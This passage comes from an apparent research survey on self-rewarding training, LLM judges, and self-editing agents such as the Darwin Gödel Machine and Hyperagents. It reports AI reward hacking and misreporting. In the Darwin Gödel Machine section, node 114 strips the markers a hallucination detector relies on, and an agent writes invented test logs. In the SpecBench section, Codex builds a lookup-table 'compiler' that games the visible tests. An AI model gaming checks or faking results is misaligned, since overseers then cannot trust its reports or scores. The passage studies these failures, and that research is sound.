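Earlier work used self-assigned grades less directly. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each instruction and grade them. They then trained the model to prefer the answers it had graded higher, and repeated the process for three rounds. Training depended only on which answers the model ranked higher, so raising every grade by the same amount would have had no effect. The risk was that the model would rank answers by something other than quality.

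Yuan and colleagues report that the model became better at both following instructions and judging answers. After three rounds, it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. But that leaderboard also uses a language model as its judge, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that the two judges shared.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods did poorly in mathematics, and instead has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. It also describes a 2024 follow-up in which the model judged its own judgements. That might make the judge more consistent, but because the same model makes both judgements, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes.

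*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for this kind of training. The reward in its training procedure is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer, so the model learns to favor answers it was already likely to write. This is a much narrower self-assessment than a written judgement, and it helps only if more likely answers tend to be better.

A model can also game its own grades without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a single language model served as both writer and evaluator, with a different prompt for each role. The evaluator commented on and scored each essay, the writer revised it, and the cycle repeated. Human annotators scored the essays by the same criteria, and the paper defined reward hacking as a significant gap between their scores and the evaluator's. Because the model's weights stayed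 fixed, any gaming had to come from revising the text to suit the evaluator.

### Do model judges favor their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text and found some self-preference in every one. The bias was small in GPT-4o and larger in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, also tended to favor each other, with a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings.

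A judge model's bias toward its own answers is hard to separate from good judgement, because those answers may be better. Suppose a judge gives its own essay 8 and another model's essay 6, while human readers give them 7 and 6. The judge has overrated its own essay by one point. If the human readers had also given 8 and 6, the scores would show no bias, even though the judge preferred its own work.

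A judge may also favor model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed data from earlier work on "AI-AI bias" and found such a shared preference, but no detectable extra preference for a judge's own text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge whether a text is its own or another model's can bias it in either direction.

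In Yuan and colleagues' method, the model compares only answers it wrote itself, so a uniform bonus for its own text would cancel out. A preference for its most typical answers would still affect the comparison, and training would make those answers more common. Uniform self-preference does more harm when a model's work has to reach a fixed score or compete with work from other sources. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* counters this bias by giving new reviewers credit for rejecting machine-written papers that a previous reviewer had accepted.

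### Using agreement as the reward

Another approach treats agreement among a model's answers as evidence of correctness, instead of asking for a grade. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question and used the most common one as the label. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing the correct answers.

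Majority voting works well when wrong answers are scattered. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives each wrong answer at most 10% of the time, a vote among 64 samples will almost always pick the right answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a vote to fail. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a different answer may win in a small sample. More samples fix only the second problem. If a misconception leads 40% of samples to the same wrong answer and 35% are right, a larger sample makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

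Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Its average across four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, though its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest level of the MATH-500 benchmark but only 17 on the hardest, which fits the idea that voting depends on what the model already knows.

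On AIME, the vote initially produced the right label only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it still does when the label is also wrong, as long as the answer and the label differ.

The 92% makes the rewards sound more useful than they are. Suppose 10 of 64 answers share a mistake, two are right, and the other 52 are wrong in various ways. The vote correctly gives 0 to those 52, so 81% of its rewards are correct. But it rewards the 10 answers that share a mistake and gives 0 to the two right ones. The update for this question will favor the wrong answer, so the gains need another explanation.

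### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes the gains to how training combines many questions. Each update adds up the adjustments from a whole batch and applies the total to one set of weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions account for nearly all the rest.

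Errors largely cancel if they push the weights in unrelated directions, but add up if they push the same way. If 100 wrong labels each push by one unit, the total is about 10 units when their directions are unrelated and 100 when they are the same. Wilson and colleagues measured the errors from majority voting on Qwen3-4B-Base and found them about as unrelated to one another as errors from random rewards. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

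They also deliberately corrupted correct rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1. Flipping the same share by length, penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, reduced it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by length reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

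This helps explain how a model can become more accurate than its original votes. Of 66 difficult test problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, even though the model hadn't trained on those problems. But training on true answers still worked better, raising majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to 77.2%.

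Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, and only briefly. Over nine consecutive steps, the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the published gains may be due more to those models than to voting.

### From agreement to one answer for everything

With longer training, agreement can stop being a sign of correctness. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. On two of them, the model matched the best results of training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward rose sharply.

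The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always win the vote. The strategy corresponds to the manipulating action in Africa and Ting's lemma, except that the model can't get the full reward by changing a single answer. It has to become consistent across samples, which may be why real improvement comes first. Giving the same answer to every question is also an error that all questions share, the kind that Wilson and colleagues found does not cancel.

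He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how voting makes a model more certain about a single question. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. Fully optimising one round of the reward would change p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83%, 93% and then 97%, while a right answer that starts at 35% would fall to under 2%. Real training moves only part of the way each round, and the calculation assumes that the majority answer stays the same. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named for this sort of failure, in which voting reinforces a wrong consensus.

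He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's top answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was right. This is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' results, because when a model trains on one problem alone, training on other problems can't correct its answer.

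All five of the tested rewards based on agreement or confidence eventually made the model worse. Its performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, a measure of how sharply the model favors particular next words. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated words are easy to predict.

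Collapse doesn't always ruin the model's reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained by majority vote performed about as well on programming and general knowledge after collapse as before. It suggests that the models learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final answer box while leaving most of the reasoning intact. This collapse is milder than the random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw, and a reader who skimmed the reasoning could easily miss it.

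### Delaying the collapse

How soon training collapses depends heavily on the model. In He and colleagues' runs, the rewards for Llama-3.1-8B stopped matching the true ones by step 40, and those for Qwen2.5-1.5B were close to that point by step 200. A version of the Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model kept over 80% of its rewards correct throughout. That run had not collapsed when it ended, although He and colleagues call collapse inevitable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that majority voting stayed stable only for a model specialised in mathematics.

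Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point, but this requires an answer key, which the method was meant to avoid.

Their second remedy was to collect all the votes from the original model before training and never update them. A model can't change these labels by becoming more uniform. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes. In Wilson and colleagues' setup, however, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the correct update.

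The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training on the full set with true answers. Choosing the problems on which the model already agreed with itself also worked, so the remedy does not need an answer key, but it does rely on agreement being a good guide at the start.

Small training sets also seem to help prevent collapse. He and colleagues trained a model on sets of different sizes for 600 steps each. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when the problems were chosen because the model's original majority answer was usually wrong. Once a model answers a few problems consistently, the reward changes it little further, whereas a steady supply of new problems reinforces a habit that earns reward on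 all of them.

Another of their experiments gives weaker evidence that wrong labels can teach something useful. They trained the model on six problems with mostly wrong labels, and it learned to solve two others. But the same kind of training had already corrected those two in the earlier experiment, so they were probably unusually easy to fix.

### When checking is easier than solving

A model's own verdict is most useful when checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 23 from 2, 3 and 7 may take several tries, but checking 2 + 3 × 7 takes a moment. The difference in difficulty is much smaller for summaries, because the judge has to work out what matters in the article, just as the writer did.

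He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, using each model's own check of its solutions as the reward. Both models did much better on new puzzles than when trained with a reward for confidence. Around step 200, the checks became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that passed. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved correctly kept rising.

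An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from just over 60% to more than 80% and did well with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one. Even when a check is easy, the reward can be wrong if the model makes mistakes in carrying it out. For Countdown, a few lines of code could do the arithmetic without error.

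## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors: agents that edit the code that measures them

Programming tasks also allow automatic checks, because a test suite can show whether the code works. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used software tests to guide a coding agent that rewrote its own program. The agent changed its harness but not the language model inside it. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests its changes instead.

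### An archive of coding agents

The system started with one simple agent that could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent in each.

In each round, the system picked a parent from its archive of earlier agents. A language model read the parent's code and the log of a task it had attempted, then proposed one improvement, written like a request to a software developer. The parent tried to make that change to its own code. The system tested the resulting agent on a coding benchmark and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it did not beat its parent. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

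Testing was expensive, so it happened in stages. Each new agent first tried 10 tasks, and agents that could edit code went on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two then tried another 140. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The choice of parent favored agents that scored well and had few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a successor to the system and give the formula for a similar rule. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

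w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + c)

where a is its score between 0 and 1, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and c is its number of working children. If m is 0.45, an agent that scores 0.50 and has nine children gets a weight of 0.062. An agent that scores only 0.20 but has no children gets 0.076, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one.

This keeps the search broad, but it would offer little protection against a false score. Suppose the three best agents have no children, two of them honestly score 0.45, and the third falsely reports 1.0. The third agent is then seven times as likely as either of the other two to become a parent. If its descendants inherit the behavior and three agents report 1.0, m also rises to 1.0, and a childless agent with a false score becomes about 120 times as likely to be picked as an honest agent at 0.45.

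In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. But the prompt that asked for an improvement included SWE-bench's private tests for the task and the results of running them. Information from the tests could therefore influence the next version of the agent, even though the agent could not see them while it worked on the task and the prompt asked for general improvements rather than fixes for one particular problem.

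### How much of the gain was real

In SWE-bench, an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of smaller programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The 30-point rise on SWE-bench is too large to be luck, since the top agents attempted 200 tasks, which gives a standard error of less than four points. But results on those tasks also helped determine which agents became parents, so the score could partly reflect adaptation to them.

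Polyglot gives an idea of how large that effect can be. The best agent solved 38.0% of a 50-task sample during the search, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both, with 14.0% and 14.2%, so the sample does not seem to have been unusually easy. The gain was 24 points on the score used for selection and 16.5 on the full benchmark. The selection score overstated the gain, as in the example of the hundred identical rules, but here most of the gain was real.

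Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents with other language models and on the benchmark that had played no part in their evolution:

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

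The third row is the best evidence, because an agent that had never been selected for its Polyglot score did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that had. The first two rows show that the changes did not depend on the quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the original run, but they don't rule out adaptation to SWE-bench. The last row is weak evidence, because a difference of 4.5 points on 200 tasks is about one standard error, unless the two agents mostly failed on the same tasks.

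The edits themselves also look like ones a programmer would want. One agent gained a tool for replacing a specific piece of text in a file, so it no longer had to overwrite the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best.

In one comparison run, the starting agent made all the changes, and the agents improved early on but the gains soon tapered off. In another, the system kept only its latest working version instead of an archive, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench because one bad edit made every later improvement harder.

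### Scoring an agent for invented tool use

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the coding score with a measure of a particular fault. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a long history of tool calls in its prompt, it sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example, it ran no tests but wrote a log showing six Django tests passing in 0.001 seconds, then summarized what each had supposedly verified. Sakana AI, one of the groups that built the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such logs became part of the agent's context, and the agent later took them as evidence that its code had passed.

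To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert special markers in the record whenever it really used a tool. The model tended to copy the markers from earlier calls when it invented a new call. The detector counted a tool use as invented if a marker appeared in text the model had written.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to 1 point per task for a log without invented tool use. If the log was clean, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

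Zhang and colleagues thought three tasks were enough because an agent that made up tool use on one task was likely to do it on the others. If the fault instead appeared independently on 30% of tasks, an unfixed agent would have a 34% chance of producing three clean logs. Over the run's 150 rounds, many such agents could have passed by chance.

The agent at node 96 in the archive had the second-highest score, 1.67. Full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third would give this average. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's output when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues considered the result a partial solution and found no hacking in it.

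Deleting invented calls addresses the harm, because the model can't later rely on a deleted log. But it could also remove the text that the detector searches, so an agent that deletes every invented call might get the same score as one that never invents any. The agent that deletes them still wastes effort and may stop before running the tests it needs. Whether deletion counts as a solution depends on whether the goal is to stop the model inventing results or relying on them.

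### How node 114 got a perfect score

Node 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent. The second changed the format of the agent's tool call records and left out the markers the detector looked for, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying fault remained. The agent's instructions had told it not to change the markers.

The agent could not edit the scoring functions, and Zhang and colleagues had also hidden them from it. But the functions relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit. Read-only scoring code would have failed against H59 in Eurisko for the same reason.

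The detector was particularly easy to defeat because it treated missing markers as success. A missing marker could mean that the model had invented nothing or that the marking had stopped working. To tell these apart, the evaluator could have checked that real tool calls still carried their markers before awarding any points, and rejected the result if they did not. A better check would have compared the agent's log with a list of commands recorded by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs.

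Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the scoring functions, but they don't report by how much. Hiding the functions therefore helped but wasn't enough. Telling the agent to leave the markers alone may even have helped draw its attention to them, by implying that they mattered.

The edit does not show whether the agent meant to fool the detector. Its comments describe a switch from text markers to a structured format, an ordinary programming change. Perhaps the model was tidying up and ignored an instruction, but selection would favor the result either way.

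Sakana AI reports that agents removed the markers in some cases, so node 114 may not have been the only one. It says the problem was easy to detect because the archive keeps a complete record of changes. A reviewer who looked at the edit behind the perfect score could see that the markers were missing, which wasn't visible from the score alone. Reviewing edits works well when one short edit produces a suspicious jump, but it would be much harder if dozens of edits each raised the score a little.

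Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and stop it. This is close to the protected meta-level that Lenat added to Eurisko. Node 114 shows that such a part would also need a source of evidence that the rest of the system can't alter.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine always used the same handwritten prompt to decide what to improve. Its design also assumed that an agent that got better at coding tasks would get better at editing itself. That assumption is reasonable for a coding agent, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own code.

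Hyperagents, the successor, removes the fixed prompt. Each agent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the codebase. It had access to earlier agents and their results, and it chose what to change. The archive and the selection of parents worked much as before.

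Zhang and colleagues list what the agents could and could not edit:

| Open to the agent's edits | Outside its reach |
|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | The evaluator |
| Memory and logging | The task data |
| Error handling and order of steps | The language model |
| The procedure for making further edits | The choice of parents, except in one experiment |

The evaluator stayed fixed, partly to prevent agents from gaming it. The agents also had no access to the test tasks, which were used only for the final measurements. Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding these tasks prevents direct leaks from the tests but does not stop an agent from gaming the training score.

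The agents did well on those tests. In one task, they had to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. The best agents from five runs had a median accuracy of 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent scored 0%, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A fairer baseline is the roughly 50% that an agent got by accepting nearly every paper.

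The meta agents seemed to learn something general about making improvements. Zhang and colleagues gave meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics 50 rounds to improve a new task agent at grading olympiad mathematics. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 62%, compared with 0% for those produced by the original meta agent. Some of that difference again came from learning the required answer format. When the original agent could also edit its meta agent, it reached 61% after 200 rounds, so the inherited meta agent may have saved time more than it raised the final accuracy.

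### Success records that the agents built themselves

Some Hyperagents wrote code to keep their own success records without being asked. One created a performance tracker that saved each generation's score and calculated a trend by comparing the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before. Another file stored conclusions about which versions had worked and why.

These records helped in at least one case. An agent added a check for predictions that were nearly all the same, which revealed that a version of the paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers, with 49% accuracy. After a correction, the predictions became more balanced and accuracy rose to 63%.

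The agents' memory entries could also mislead. One entry listed generation 55 as the most accurate, at 63%, and generation 64 as the best balanced, at 61%. The agents judged 100 papers at a time, which gives each figure a standard error of about five points, so the two versions may have been equally accurate. But generation 66's accuracy fell to 52% and it accepted 94% of papers, which is hard to dismiss as noise. The agent attributed this to phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the prompt, but it had not tested those phrases separately.

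The trend can also mislead because successive generations may come from different branches of the archive. The average could rise because the system has started picking better parents, even if recent edits aren't helping. To judge the edits, the tracker would have to compare each agent with its own parent.

A wrong conclusion in an agent's memory could misdirect the next edit, but the fixed evaluator limited the damage because it produced the official score independently of that memory.

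In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The newest agent in the archive chose the parents. In every run, the agents developed versions of a well-known rule that balances picking high scorers against trying less-explored options. Average test performance was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the handwritten rule, and none of the differences was statistically significant. There is therefore little sign that handing this decision to the agents helped. Doing so would also make a false score more dangerous, because a flawed agent could also choose which agents reproduced.

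### An audit of the released runs

The experiment with node 114 covered one fault and one detector. Wang and colleagues searched more widely for what they call harness tampering, using a language model to audit the published edits from five systems.

Their scheme labels each suspect edit with the stage of the loop in which it occurs, such as evaluation or recording, and the obligation it breaks.

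| Obligation | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the procedure for that calculation or decision |
| Authorization and access | The action stays within permitted limits |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
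| Provenance | Each item has the correct source, run and version |
| Completeness | Every required item is present |

H59, for example, would be a provenance failure in recording, because it put the wrong name on a discovery. The labels depend on what changed in the code, regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit raised the score.

Nobody had a verified list of tampering in real runs, so Wang and colleagues made test cases. They took recorded edits from three of the systems and had a language model insert pairs of further edits. The two edits in each pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. This made it hard for an auditor to succeed by recognizing the style of the inserted code. A simple classifier based on the wording of the code scored below random guessing on one of the main measures, so vocabulary did not distinguish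 the edits that broke an obligation from those that did not.

The audit used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively cheap model. It found 74.9% of the inserted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the inserted harmless edits. Sol, a model in the same family, found 86.7% but wrongly flagged 9.3% and cost about 30 times as much.

The audited systems included the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design new ones, and AFlow searches for better workflows. ScientistOne is an automated research system that does not rewrite its own harness, though its agents can change their workspace.

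| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No usable family tree |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The figures in the last column are averages over several runs. The audit covered only the main runs in each paper, so it probably left out node 114.

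### How many of the flags are false alarms?

A false-positive rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to each harmless edit, and one iteration can contain many. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag among ten harmless edits would be

1 − 0.937¹⁰ = 0.48

On the same assumption, 15 harmless edits per iteration would be enough to flag 63% of iterations, the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine, without any tampering. About 20 would match the rate for Hyperagents, and three would match the rate for AFlow. Some of the differences between systems may therefore come from the size of their edits.

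The real errors are probably not independent, and independent false alarms cannot fully explain the ADAS results. If such false alarms flagged 84.6% of iterations, they would produce about 1.8 findings per iteration, but the auditor reported 1.12, spread more evenly than they would be by chance. ADAS may have made a similar questionable edit in most iterations, or Luna may have tended to report about one problem whenever it read a long change.

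The 6.3% rate also may not apply to ordinary code. The harmless test edits closely resembled tampering, so an auditor might make fewer mistakes on routine changes. But the rate counts only mistakes on the inserted edits, not any false flags on the rest of the code, which had no verified labels. Luna also missed a quarter of the inserted tampering, so the true number of problems could be higher than it reported.

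The breakdown by type is less reliable than the totals. Wang and colleagues report that 59% of the findings in Hyperagents concerned evaluation, while recording was prominent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, at 30%. But in tests, Luna both detected the tampering and identified the correct stage only 40.2% of the time. It got the stage right for little more than half of the edits it detected.

The 59% figure also calls for caution because Hyperagents could not edit the official evaluator. Many of those findings probably concern measuring code that the agents wrote for themselves, such as the performance tracker. A fault in that code could misdirect the next edit but could not directly raise the benchmark score.

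### What the surviving edits mean

Finding several suspect edits in a final agent doesn't establish that selection favors tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 findings per iteration, so a lineage of three edits would accumulate about 3.5 findings even if they had no effect on selection. For Hyperagents, five or six edits would be enough to reach 5.2. Testing whether selection favored the suspect edits would require comparing how often they occur in the winning lineage and in the branches that died out.

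Early edits are also likely to survive whether or not they are harmful, because an edit near the root of a family tree passes to most later agents unless one of them undoes it.

The audit's findings can be consistent with Sakana AI's statement that its reviews found changes focused solely on improving coding, because the audit and the reviews had different criteria. For example, an agent might shorten a log to fit more useful information in its prompt and drop a required entry along the way. A reviewer looking for bad aims would pass that edit, even though the log would be incomplete by the audit's criteria.

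The flags also do not show that the benchmark gains were false. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, and faulty bookkeeping in its own code would not have helped it pass another benchmark's tests. The same agent can contain both good and bad edits. Researchers could separate them by undoing the flagged edits in a final agent, one at a time, and running the agent with and without each edit on both the selection benchmark and tasks from outside the search. If undoing an edit lowered only the selection score, the edit had raised that score without making the agent more capable.

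## Code and prompt optimisers checked against tests they could not see

Testing an evolved agent on outside tasks shows how much of its gain is real, but researchers usually run these tests only after the search has ended. Some have also kept a hidden score during the search, which shows when it diverges from the score the system is optimising.

### Kernels that are fast only in the benchmark

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 43 GPU kernels to speed up. A kernel is a small program that does one part of a calculation on a graphics chip, such as normalising a layer of a neural network. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran by itself. The hidden score was how fast a whole model trained with the new kernel in place.

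The agents also worked on ten ALE-Bench problems involving tasks such as scheduling and packing. For these, the visible score came from a limited set of test instances and the hidden score from the full set.

The study used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. At each of a run's 100 steps, the agent edited the code and ran the visible test, and a tree search used the results to choose which version to work on next. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. By this definition, 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking.

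Some of the kernel runs were clearly exploits. For example, an agent could make a kernel faster by turning off the gradients that training needs, or by tuning it to a narrow set of input shapes. But the definition of hacking probably also covers some honest work. If a kernel takes 2% of training time and an agent doubles its speed, training takes only 1% less time. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain, and the run would count as hacking.

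On the kernel tasks, the share with an improved visible score exceeded the share with an improved hidden score by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 of the search and 57.8 at step 100. The paper's abstract calls this gap the hacking rate, but it can be lower than the share of tasks that improved only on the visible score, because tasks that improved only on the hidden score are subtracted from it. The gap could also have widened without the code getting worse, if the search kept finding visible gains after the real ones had run out.

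Zhao and colleagues also tested whether self-critique would help. At certain steps, the model reviewed its past edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included a warning.

| When the model reviewed its work | Hacking on kernels | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
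| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. That is hard to explain, so I wouldn't put much weight on the 15% result. Reviewing each new best score had the lowest hacking rate on kernels and the highest on ALE-Bench. None of the reviews changed how the search chose between versions, so if the model wrote an exploit despite a warning, the search could still choose it for its visible score.

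### SpecBench: features that work only separately

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers then built a benchmark of 30 larger programming tasks. The tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each comes with a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The hidden tests check combinations of those features. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may do both in one query.

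The score gap is simply

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Zhao and colleagues say that the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program for each task passes both sets.

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

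The most blatant exploit came from OpenAI's Codex agent, which was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded this partly working program in favour of the lookup table, which had a higher visible score but didn't work at all.

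Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. In such cases, the agent may have just failed at a difficult task rather than deliberately exploited the tests.

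Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of visible tests mattered by letting the agents see tests that combined features, while keeping the original hidden tests. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth nine points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Where seeing the combined tests made no difference, the gap probably reflected the difficulty of the work more than gaming of the score.

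Longer searches had a less clear effect here than on the kernels. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in later steps. It stayed flatter when the search refined the best version found so far, but it did not close under any of the three search methods.

Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap partly measures ability. But Rogero cites a report from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, both of which generally found more hacking by more capable models. The GPT family was an exception in Cursor's report, and the Claude family was an exception in ImpossibleBench.

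### What a compiler's test suite left out

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that nobody had optimised for SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler's 186,000 lines under human supervision, using the GCC "torture" suite of over 900 C programs as a guide. The compiler passed the whole suite. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the compiler could pass it while accepting many invalid ones.

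The 83.3% probably overstates how well the compiler does on tests it hadn't seen. Tests hidden from one system may have been used to build another, and 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite itself. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

### How a judge without a rubric won

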